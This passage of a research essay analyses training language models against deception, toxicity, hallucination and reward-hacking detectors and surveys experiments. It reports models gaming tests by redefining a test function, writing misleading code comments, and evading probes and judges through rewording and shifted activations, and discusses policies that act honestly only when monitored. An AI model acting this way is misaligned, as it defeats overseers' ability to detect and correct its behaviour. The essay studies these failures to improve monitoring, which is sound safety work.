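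### Secrecy and simple proxies

Garrabrant offers two remedies, without much confidence in either. One is to keep the proxy secret, as an employer might do with its performance measures. He expects this to help only against adversaries that are not superintelligent.

Secrecy can't protect a detector that is part of the training signal. Gradients through the probe transmit its direction to the weights, even if no text describes the probe. Rewards leak information about the detector more slowly. Suppose hedging lowers an answer's reward by 1 point, and rewards otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 2. Comparing 32 hedged answers with 32 plain ones would, on average, show a difference of two standard errors. The training algorithm in effect makes this comparison for the policy, and a training run may score many thousands of answers.

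Secrecy is more useful for a detector that stays out of training. OpenAI's results suggest why, since models that knew they were being tested but misjudged the test's purpose did badly. A strategic policy that suspected a probe but didn't know which property or layer it used would have a similar problem. Its safest response might be to behave honestly, as the developer wants, but only while it suspects it is being monitored.

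Cam proposes removing details of training environments, tests and oversight methods from the data that potentially dangerous models learn from. Cam acknowledges that this proposal relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and calls for more experiments before formal recommendations. Models that can search the web could find some of this information after training. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Filtering would also not address evasive habits or a goal-free optimiser, because neither depends on knowing about the detector.

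Garrabrant's other remedy is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. His example is a plan to reach Mars. If the only criterion is speed, a plan that also serves someone else's purposes may lose to a faster one that doesn't. He stresses that this remedy isn't a good one, and that extremal effects would still be disastrous.

Even a linear probe, which is only a weighted sum, may be an unsuitable proxy, because many different answers can get nearly the same score and the sigmoid makes the remaining differences tiny. An answer with a total of −10 has a deception probability of about 0.00005. With λ = 2, lowering the total further can gain at most 0.0001 in reward, so there is almost no pressure left to remove a product recommendation or a lie. Optimising the total itself would restore the pressure but risk extremal effects. Optimising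 hard enough to leave no room for W might leave no room for a useful answer either. For example, if "I don't know" gets the lowest deception score, the highest-scoring policy gives that answer to every question.

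## Measurements that tell the four effects apart

Suppose a developer trains a model against the deception probe, and the share of answers that the probe flags falls from 30 to 4 percent. The model may have become honest, but regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects can all produce the same fall. Telling success from failure requires a measure of deception that doesn't use the probe. If the training failed, other tests can then narrow down the cause.

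### Measuring the behaviour itself

The basic measurement is the share of deceptive answers before and after training. In a dataset such as DolusChat, a grader can check each answer against the background facts without access to activations.

The developer should then compare the actual rate with the rate that the scores predict. To get the prediction, they calibrate the score on the original model's answers and apply that calibration to the trained model's scores. This allows for ordinary noise. If training only made answers that score well more common, a given score would mean the same as before and the prediction would be about right. A much higher actual rate points to an extremal, causal or adversarial effect.

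A model can also become less deceptive by making fewer claims. Prasad and colleagues checked for this in their work on hallucinations by counting the factual claims in each answer. The average was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Google's Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time, so there was no sign that overall quality had dropped.

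### What probe accuracy can show

The training probe's recall on the model's new answers usually falls even if training succeeds, because the remaining lies are mostly ones the probe would have missed before training too. A better test is to run the same labelled answers through the model before and after training. Since the text is fixed, any loss of probe accuracy must come from changed activations.

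A held-out probe helps to show how specific the failure is to the training probe. It should still mostly work if the activations have shifted along the training probe's direction, but not if they have lost a cue that both probes use. A retrained probe shows whether lies are still linearly readable.

Researchers should report both recall and AUROC because the two can diverge. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against a frozen probe lowered the scores of both harmful and benign answers until the average harmful answer was on the benign side of the threshold, though the two groups remained separable. A new threshold can correct a uniform shift like this, but researchers need a new probe if AUROC falls substantially.

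### Separating changes in text from changes in activations

Frozen-model scoring divides a fall in the probe's score into the part due to new text and the part due to changed activations. Suppose the score, w·h + b, averages 3 for the original model's lies and −1 for the trained model's lies, each computed from the activations of the model that wrote them. If the trained model's lies average 2 when the original model processes them, the new text accounts for 1 point of the fall and the changed activations for 3. If the two changes add up, the original lies should average 0 when the trained model processes them. Any other average means that the changes interact.

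Prasad and colleagues ran best-of-32 selection with probes reading the original model's activations, then with probes reading the trained policy's, and the success rates were almost the same. This suggests that training hadn't changed how the probes ranked a given text. The comparison couldn't detect an exploit in the text itself, because both models would process the same text.

### Control runs matched for distance

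Almost any training causes some drift, so the developer also needs a control run that doesn't use the detector. The control could use the same prompts and algorithm but reward something else, such as shorter answers. It is better to compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the original model on the same prompts, since matching the number of training steps isn't enough. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps can roughly quadruple it. If a held-out probe's AUROC falls by 0.10 in the detector run and by 0.07 in the control, only 0.03 of the drop is attributable to the detector.

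Even then, equal KL doesn't guarantee equal drift, because KL depends only on outputs. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can move far without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Several controls with different objectives would show how much ordinary drift varies.

### Changing the method and the pressure

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so it is a useful baseline for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning leads to much more deception than best-of-n using the same total reward at the same KL, training has probably changed the model's encodings or led it to produce new kinds of text.

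Matching the KL takes some care because the usual formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can give a value far above the true one, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84. But if a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the KL can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula should work better for long answers that rarely repeat.

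Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods, and found that selection and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores rather than equal KL. Even then, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and goal and later reached a higher peak on the goal. Their reward models scored only text, so changes in the policy's encodings can't explain these differences. A modest difference between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of re-encoding.

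A series of runs with more steps or larger penalties gives further evidence. If noise is the only problem and is normally distributed, honesty keeps improving, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from the start of the curve. For example, if the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance d and the goal's initial coefficient α is 0.8, the regressional part is 0.2, but this estimate would also include any other effect that begins immediately.

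An extremal effect eventually reduces honesty, while a causal effect may persist until the penalty λ outweighs the reward for lying. A larger penalty can therefore help if the effect is causal but do harm if it is extremal.

The developer can also correct the score for a suspected cue and repeat the series. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar test for answer length in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and answer quality but didn't reduce over-optimisation, so length was not the only cause.

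Finally, the developer can test for a strategic policy by removing the detector and any sign of it, then measuring deception again without further training.

### The predicted patterns

The table shows what each effect would produce by itself. "New answers" are those the trained model writes, and "fixed answers" are labelled answers from before training.

| Measurement | Success | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
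|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | Low | Falls less than raw scores suggest | Well above the calibrated prediction | Well above the calibrated prediction | High, perhaps only when unobserved |
| Training probe's recall, new answers | Usually falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Held-out probe, new answers | Accurate | Accurate if its errors are independent | Often fails | Fails if it uses the same cue | Depends on the evasion |
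| Retrained probe | Accurate | Accurate | Usually accurate | Usually accurate | Uncertain |
| Frozen-model scoring of new lies | Little difference | Little difference | Higher scores if activations became unusual | Higher scores if the model re-encoded lies | Either |
| Fixed answers, compared with control | No extra loss | No extra loss | Extra loss if activations became unusual | Extra loss if the model re-encoded lies | Either |
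| Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Both help | Both help | Both can fail | Reinforcement learning usually fails more | Either can fail |
| Rising pressure | Honesty improves | Honesty improves more slowly than the score | Honesty improves, then worsens | Little change until the penalty is large enough | No fixed pattern |
| Detector removed | No change | No change | No change | No change | May change at once |

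### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses reinforcement learning with a task reward and a penalty of λ = 1 on the probe's score, computed from the policy's current activations. The trained model's KL divergence from the original is 1.2, and the control run has the same KL. Each test uses 1,000 prompts with known facts.

| Measurement | Original model | After optimisation |
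|---|---|---|
| Answers the training probe flags | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| Deception rate | 30% | 24% |
| Training probe, new answers | Recall 90%, AUROC 0.97 | Recall 10%, AUROC 0.86 |
| Held-out probe, new answers | Recall 88% | Recall 19% |
| Retrained probe, new answers | AUROC 0.97 | AUROC 0.95 |
| Frozen-model scoring of new lies | Recall 90% | Recall 16% |
| Training probe, fixed answers | Recall 90% | Recall 82% |
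| Training probe, fixed answers, control run | Recall 90% | Recall 84% |
| Deception rate, best of 8 on the same total reward | 30% | 22% |
| Deception rate at λ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | 30% | 28%, 24%, 23%, 5% |
| Deception rate with the detector removed | 30% | 25% |

Noise can't explain the result. Before training, 88.5 percent of the answers the probe flagged and 4.3 percent of those it passed were lies. If those rates had held after training, the 39 flagged and 961 passed answers would have included 76 lies, but they included 240. Training did reduce the number of lies a little, from 300 to 240.

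New text accounts for 74 of the 80 points of lost recall, because the probe catches only 16 percent of the new lies even with the original model's activations. On fixed answers, the trained model loses 8 points and the control loses 6. That 2-point difference is only 6 lies out of 300, which could easily be chance. The held-out probe also fails, as expected if both probes relied on the same cue in the text.

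That text can be familiar. Best-of-8 selection produces almost as much deception as training, although the formula gives it a KL of only 1.2. In every 1,000 answers, the original model already told 30 lies that the probe missed. If such lies are equally likely on every prompt, the chance that a set of eight answers includes at least one is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent. The sharp fall in deception at λ = 4 also fits a causal effect better than an extremal one. Removing the detector changes the deception rate by 1 point, less than the standard error of 1.9, so there is no sign that the model is acting strategically.

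The failure is probably a causal Goodhart effect that acts through wording, and the developer can test this by editing the answers. Suppose the new lies no longer contain hedges. If restoring the hedges raised recall under frozen-model scoring from 16 to 79 percent, the loss of hedging would explain most of the failure.

### Mixed effects and few remaining lies

When several effects occur together, recall can hide their separate contributions. Suppose a lie has a total of 3, the threshold is 0, and rewording and drift each lower the total by 2. Either change alone leaves the lie at 1, so the probe still flags it, but together they bring it to −1 and the probe misses it. Testing each change separately would show no loss of recall, but the average total would show both drops.

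Successful training creates a different problem by leaving few lies to test on. With only ten lies, each determines a tenth of the AUROC, so moving one lie's score from above every honest answer's to below them all lowers the AUROC by 0.1. For a true AUROC of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.01 with 300 lies among 1,000 answers and about 0.07 with 10. If none of the 1,000 answers is a lie, the AUROC is undefined, and the developer can conclude only that the deception rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 0.3 percent. Testing on fixed answers provides more lies, but they aren't the kind that the trained model tells.

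### Graders that share the detector's blind spots

Wehner and Fritz used the same text classifier to label the examples for fitting their probes and to measure toxicity after training, so the labels and the toxicity measurements could contain the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues also reused their labelling process for evaluation, but they audited the labels by hand.

Such a grader could make the invented run look successful even though it failed. If the grader caught every lie the probe flags but only a fifth of the lies the probe misses, the measured deception rate would fall from 27.6 to 6.7 percent, slightly better than the calibrated prediction of 7.6 percent. The true rate falls only from 30 to 24 percent.

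A small audit would expose the error if it focused on answers that both the probe and the grader had passed. About 19 percent of these would be lies, so carefully checking 100 of them should turn up around 19.

### Retrained probes that use a new correlate

A retrained probe can succeed by detecting something that has become associated with lies, such as a topic. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, one trained model answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, yet a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

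A high AUROC doesn't show that behaviour improved. In one of the models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against a frozen probe left harmful compliance high, while training against an updated probe reduced it, yet a retrained linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90 in both cases. The probes were tested on answers from a dataset, so the results showed that the models could still distinguish harmful text, but not how often they wrote it.

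Refitting can also create differences that don't come from the model. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and varied only the system prompt that told it to deceive rivals. Across 14 versions of the prompt, refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both kinds of probe.

To test for a new correlate, the developer can change the background facts so that the same answer is true in one prompt and false in another. A probe that responds only to topic or wording would give both versions about the same score. A probe that scores them differently might still only be comparing the answer with a copy of the stated facts. In Jayabahu's experiments with Gemma 2 9B, a probe could recover a fact stated in the prompt by layer 4, but could not recover a fact the model had to infer through layer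 16.

### Effects these tests can't separate

Causal and adversarial effects are the hardest pair to separate. A strategic policy that always assumes it is being scored could produce the same text and activations as a policy that evades the detector out of habit. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through the other effects, so finding that a model reworded its lies doesn't show whether it had a goal in doing so.

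The same change can also be both extremal and causal. Training through a probe may lower w·h without changing behaviour and, in the same step, push activations outside the range of the examples used to fit the probe. Scoring with a frozen model, holding the answers fixed and retraining the probe would give the same results whichever label is used. Regressional and causal effects can overlap too when the scorer is frozen, because training against it resembles heavy selection. Editing the text can identify the cue, but which label to use is still partly a matter of definition.

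Heavy-tailed noise can look like an extremal effect because, as the threshold rises, the average honesty of the selected answers first improves and then falls back towards the model's average. A fall below the model's average would rule this explanation out, because selecting high scores can't reduce average honesty if the errors are independent of honesty.

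## Experiments that trained models against detectors

Researchers have trained language models against probes for toxicity, hallucination and cheating, then measured those behaviours separately. The results vary a lot, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the probe scored text from before training, new text read by an unchanged model, or the activations of the model being trained.

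### Choosing preferred answers with a probe

Wehner and Fritz trained a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gives toxic replies. They showed the model toxic comments from online discussions and asked it to respond. Its replies to 10,000 comments, scored for toxicity, supplied the preference pairs. The scores came from one probe, from the average of ten probes or, for comparison, from a text classifier that reads only the words. The same classifier then judged each trained model's replies to 100 new comments:

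| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23% | – | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on probe scores left the probes more accurate than training on the classifier did, the opposite of what Goodhart's law might suggest. Wehner and Fritz suspect that preference training pushes the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones.

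A simpler explanation for why the probes survived is that the original model wrote all the replies, and the probes scored them, before training began. Training couldn't reward the policy for encoding toxicity differently, because the probes never scored its new activations, or for finding a new kind of reply, because the pairs were fixed. This doesn't explain why the classifier did more damage, since its pairs were fixed too. Perhaps training on the classifier left mostly borderline toxic replies, which would be hard for any probe to separate from harmless ones.

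The difference may also be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and warn that the results are noisy. With 100 replies per model, the fall from 23 to 14 percent has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 20. If the AUCs come from a similar number of replies, of which only 11 to 15 are toxic, the gap between 0.866 and 0.938 is less than one standard error.

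This experiment shows no sign of a causal or extremal effect, but it could have detected only a large one. It also can't measure the regressional error, because there is no calibrated prediction to compare with the toxicity rate and the grader has the blind spot described earlier.

Preference training can also subtract a detector's score from the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use this to stop a model from learning traits that happen to be common among preferred answers:

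r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward and s is a detector's score for the trait. Suppose cheerful answers earn 1 extra point because labellers like them, and the cheerfulness score is 2 points higher for such answers. Then λ = 0.5 cancels the bonus, so the reward no longer pushes the model to be more or less cheerful. This is gentler than pushing the detector's score as low as possible, but a cheerful answer that the detector misses still keeps its bonus.

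To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the fine-tuning prompts to show the trait. For 5 percent of the preference prompts, they made the preferred answer show it and the rejected one neutral. Subtracting the trait's score reduced the share of responses that a judge found to express it, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. This shows that a detector's score can change behaviour. However, these traits are easy to see in the text, and a model loses little by dropping them. The comparison also measures only the behaviour, not whether the detector still detects the trait after training.

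Wehner and Fritz cite Cundy and Gleave's finding that preference training with lie detectors can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on how the training is set up.

### Differentiating through the probe

In a second set of runs, Wehner and Fritz used the probe as a penalty in the loss function while the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments. They wanted to let a model learn from unfiltered data without becoming more toxic.

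The penalty hardly reduced toxic replies. Training without it raised their share from 22 to 38 percent, and training with it raised the share to 35 percent, whether the penalty used one probe or ten. That difference of 3 replies in 100 is less than half its standard error. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the model trained without a penalty. The AUC of held-out probes fell from 0.957 to 0.947, while that of retrained probes rose from 0.958 to 0.973. We would expect this pattern if the model still encoded toxicity but along a slightly different direction. With only one seed, however, changes this small could be noise.

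Varying the strength of the penalty provides better evidence. Wehner and Fritz tried penalty weights (λ) of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with each of three ways of combining ten probes. Across the twelve runs, 32 to 42 percent of replies were toxic, compared with 40 percent in a run without a penalty. The best method, which alternated between the probes, gave 37, 36, 32 and 34 percent. A thousandfold increase in the penalty therefore had little effect on how often the model wrote toxic replies.

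The loss may explain this. Its first term rewards the model for predicting toxic comments well, and its second rewards it for encoding the same comments as harmless. The model can satisfy both terms by changing how it encodes the comments, whereas becoming less toxic would satisfy only the second. This would be a clear case of the causal Goodhart effect. Wehner and Fritz think the scores of toxic and harmless examples fell together, which would explain why the AUC stayed high, but they report no measurement of this.

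The probe may also have been a poor measure from the start. Wehner and Fritz fitted it on replies written by the model but applied the penalty to comments written by people. If the probe measured something else on those comments, lowering its score would do little about toxic replies, even if the model really reduced what the probe measured. A sharp fall in the probe's average score on fixed comments would point to re-encoding.

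### Rewards from an unchanged model

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own hallucinations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked about 5 million claims in the original model's answers and found 23 percent of them unsupported. The researchers used these labels to build four probes. Two monitor answers, one by locating factual claims and the other by estimating whether each claim is hallucinated. The remaining two supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

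The headline result is a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations, but training against the probes accounts for only part of it. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers:

- The trained policy avoided 10 without any help from the monitoring probes.
- Inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it prevented another 35, because the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer.
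- The retractions and corrections themselves resolved 13, after allowing for any new errors.

The other 42 percent remained. These figures also include the effect of choosing the best of 32 retractions or corrections at each point. The original model, with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31 percent. Reinforcement learning and best-of-32 selection together therefore added roughly 27 percentage points.

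Some of the 35 points may come from the model making fewer claims. With inserted corrections, the average answer contained 59.1 factual claims instead of 63.6. The original model made about 15 unsupported claims per answer on the prompts used to build the probes, so leaving out 4.5 claims would account for at most about 30 of the 35 points, even if all of them would have been false. Saying less is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it is different from getting more facts right.

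Because the reward probes scored a frozen model's activations, the policy couldn't raise its reward by re-encoding. Prasad and colleagues still thought the probes might work less well on the trained policy's activations, but selecting interventions with either model's activations gave almost the same success rates. They ran this check on only one seed, and it could have missed a shift that moved all the probes' scores up or down together, since that wouldn't change which intervention was selected.

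Prasad and colleagues also found no sign that optimisation had gone too far. The share of hallucinations that the policy corrected, as judged by Gemini, was still rising when training stopped after 360 steps. Without any training, best-of-n selection kept improving up to n = 256. An extremal effect would eventually have reversed these gains, so any such effect would need more optimisation pressure than they applied. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer degenerate into poor text, which they attribute to pushing the model out of its normal distribution. But the direct cause was inserting the corrections, not optimising the reward.

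Regressional error is likely, but it hasn't been measured because the reported results don't compare the probes' predicted success rate on the selected interventions with the actual rate. The reward's ratings for legibility and staying on topic also made it harder to earn a high score with odd text. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained on a correctness probe alone, without these ratings or the frozen scorer, and accuracy collapsed. Prasad and colleagues think learning the task was easier for their policy than evading the probes, but accept that further optimisation might change this.

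### Penalising or screening out test-cheating

Cheating on a programming test is easier to verify than toxicity or hallucination, which both need a fallible judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and a reward of 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles. A program called run_tests() checked each solution, but the model could exploit a loophole by defining its own version, which replaced the real one. This is a form of reward hacking. Running the real tests shows exactly which answers are hacks, so the measure of behaviour doesn't depend on any detector.

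In the team's first experiments, in December 2025, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps and then exploited it in 79 percent of test answers. The researchers tried three monitors: the ground truth, a linear probe fitted on hacks from the same environment, and a language model that judged the code. Each monitor either imposed a penalty of 3 on flagged answers or screened them out, so that they had no influence on the weights. With three runs per condition, hacking took over in this many:

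| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Screening removes flagged hacks from the training data, so the model never learns to avoid them, but hacks that the monitor misses still earn the full reward. When the monitor flags many answers, the missed hacks also make up a larger share of what remains. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the answers, and hacking then came to dominate the rest. Even with perfect screening, 0.9 percent of test answers were hacks, possibly because the model kept learning to redefine the test program in answers that were otherwise correct.

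Some of these runs showed signs of evasion. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training in runs where hacking took over, but hardly changed in the others. In one run screened by the judge, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In a run screened by the probe, the code came to contain more comments, including some that misdescribed it. With so few runs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the monitors had caused these changes.

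*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper by the same team, adds a medical environment that partly rewards the model for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. It reports that models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later paper, which used ten runs per condition, reports less encouraging results.

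### Random errors and exploitable errors

For the later experiments, Wong and colleagues fitted their main probe on data from outside the programming environment, as a developer who hadn't yet seen the loophole would have to. They penalised answers that the probe flagged in some runs and answers that a larger language model flagged in others. In most runs, the model still ended up exploiting the loophole. Models trained against the probe finished slightly worse at programming than before training, despite a KL penalty.

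They compared these monitors with simulated ones, which start from the ground truth and flip a random share of the labels. A simulated monitor's mistakes don't depend on the content of the answer, so the model can't learn to cause them. This isolates the regressional effect. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random noise therefore can't explain why the real monitors failed, and their errors must have depended on something the model could change.

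Random errors can still matter. Suppose a monitor has accuracy a on both hacks and honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems when it tries honestly. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are:

Hacking: 3.5 − 3a

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, these come to 0.80 and 1.25, which match Wong and colleagues' figures. Setting the two equal shows that honesty does better when s exceeds 2(1 − a). A monitor with 90 percent accuracy is therefore enough if the model can solve more than 20 percent of the problems, but with 70 percent accuracy the model must be able to solve more than 60 percent.

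Before training, the model solved only about 12 percent of the problems. At that success rate, hacking earns 0.80 under the 90 percent monitor and an honest attempt earns 0.56, so the outcome may depend on whether the model discovers the loophole before or after it gets better at programming. This would help explain why runs that differ only in the order of the problems can end so differently. The formula also predicts that easier problems reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that they did, with and without a monitor.

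*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also reports that interventions that give the model more information about the monitor suppress hacking better but lead to evasion more often. The researchers used these findings to design monitors for the medical environment and for one in which the model writes biographies and gains reward by inventing facts. The conference abstract reports that hacking fell from 70–100 percent to zero in these environments. The full paper claims only that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training.

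### Changed wording, then changed activations

Wong and colleagues distinguished two ways the policy could evade the probe. In what they call semantic evasion, the policy writes hacks that the probe misses even on the original model's activations. In representation evasion, the probe gives the same hack a lower score on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. They measured representation drift as the difference between these two scores.

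In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation drift followed only after hacking had become common. By the end, the average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). A developer who examined only the final model would find both changes and might blame the new activations for a failure that began with the text.

No gradient passed through the probe, so these results also show that activations can change a lot when a model is trained with an ordinary reward penalty, which is consistent with the earlier discussion of policy gradients.

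A probe suppressed hacking much better when it was fitted on hacks from the environment itself. Its data came from three runs without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the same order of problems and the probe as a penalty, hacking never took over and the drift was 0.00. In seven runs with other orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32. They infer that a probe must target a run's representations very precisely to prevent drift completely. That would be a severe limit, because nobody can fit a probe on a training run that hasn't happened. However, three runs are a small sample, and a lower score isn't evasion unless the hacking continues.

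The judge's failures look more like the causal effect of wording described earlier. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5 percent in unmonitored runs to 29 percent in runs with the judge, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. Wong and colleagues conclude that simple tricks fool the judge, but the judge's accuracy on hacks had a correlation of only −0.03 with each of these features. The strongest correlation they highlight, −0.12, was for code comments, which fell from 33 to 26 percent of the code under the judge. Either many small features add up, or something else in the text matters more. Adding and removing explanations in otherwise identical hacks would directly test their effect on the judge.

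### Drift without a detector

The order of events doesn't show why the activations changed. In a later discussion of these results, another researcher suggested that training on successful hacks might have changed what the models represent as deceptive, rather than teaching them to fool the probe in particular. If a model no longer represents replacing the tests as cheating, a probe for something like deception will have less to detect.

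The same researcher tested this by measuring the probe's score on hacks and asking each model 20 questions about whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable:

| Training | Change in probe score on hacks | Answers that endorse overriding |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with the probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
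| Imitating hacks from the probe-penalty runs | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Imitating sneaky hacks that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

About two-thirds of the drift occurred without any penalty from the probe. In the imitation runs, a model that only copied the hacks showed as much drift as the one trained against the probe, so the text alone was enough to produce the change in activations.

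The probe penalty may still have contributed to the drift indirectly. It may have favoured sneakier hacks, and training on those may then have changed the activations more. In one pair of examples, a hack from a run without the penalty openly called its code a placeholder, while one from a run with the penalty printed plausible-looking output. If this explanation is right, the Goodhart effect first changes the text the model writes, and that change largely causes the drift in activations.

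Wong and colleagues had examined whether the drift was specific to the layer that the probe read. The later discussion attributes the large shift in that layer to its strong signal for deception, and notes that an unmonitored layer also shifted a lot, including in models never trained with a probe. These were quick follow-up experiments, and a difference of four answers on a 20-question quiz is weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't match the runs for KL divergence or hacking rate. Even so, the imitation results make it hard to treat the drift as proof that a policy learned to hide from its detector. They also don't support an adversarial reading, since imitation requires neither knowledge of the probe nor a goal to protect.

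### A "shortcut" direction in the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a detector that needs no examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence describes someone taking a shortcut and the other describes someone doing the job properly. In one pair, the first person closes support tickets without fixing anything, to improve a metric, and the second fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction d, which correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs. On programming answers, projections onto d distinguished hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

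The models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, could also rewrite the tests. Both followed the same course in five runs each. For about 10 steps, they rewrote the tests but failed their own versions. They then tried to solve the problems properly until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that printed results and checked nothing. They seem to have returned to hacking because honest attempts earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, though Llama still returned to hacking. Limiting how many correct answers could count in each step made the hacking start earlier. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which hacking is worthwhile when honest attempts rarely succeed.

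To use the direction in training, Wu and Tang computed the score h·d for each answer and converted it into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for its group. Answers with a positive z-score lost reward in one of two ways:

Additive: r′ = r − αz

Multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

With α = 2, they then measured how often the models hacked when they could rewrite the tests, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't:

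| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also reduced hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

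Wu and Tang say the multiplicative penalty works because it is concentrated on high-reward answers. A simpler reason may be that it makes the reward for hacking negative. For any positive z, σ(z) is above 0.5, so with α = 2 the multiplier is negative. The reward for a successful hack with z = 1 falls from 3.5 to about −1.6. The additive version leaves the same hack with 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt that compiles. With α = 1, the multiplicative version leaves it with 0.94, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84 percent of the time. As in the earlier example of hedged lies, the penalty changes little until it outweighs the gain from bad behaviour.

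Wu and Tang write that they took the activations at the last token of the prompt, which can't be right as described. In a language model of this kind, those activations depend only on the prompt, so all the answers in a group would have the same score, every z-score would be zero, and there would be no penalty. Given how much hacking fell, they presumably read the score from the answers or compared answers across prompts. The choice matters because only a score taken from the answer could respond to its wording.

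The remaining hacks could have several causes. The penalty depends on the group average, so in a group made up entirely of hacks, many would have negative z-scores and keep their full reward, even with a perfect detector. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to hack with a lower shortcut score. Wu and Tang confirmed that the direction hardly changed in models trained with or without the loophole, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, but they didn't check the models trained against the direction. Their results show that optimising the score reduced the behaviour, but not whether the detector was still accurate afterwards. They also reported no measure of variation between runs, a serious gap given how much such runs varied for Wong and colleagues.

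### The experiments side by side

The last column of the table gives the Goodhart effects that each experiment supports or counts against.

| Study and model | Detector and training route | Behaviour afterwards | Detector afterwards | Main weakness | Goodhart effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
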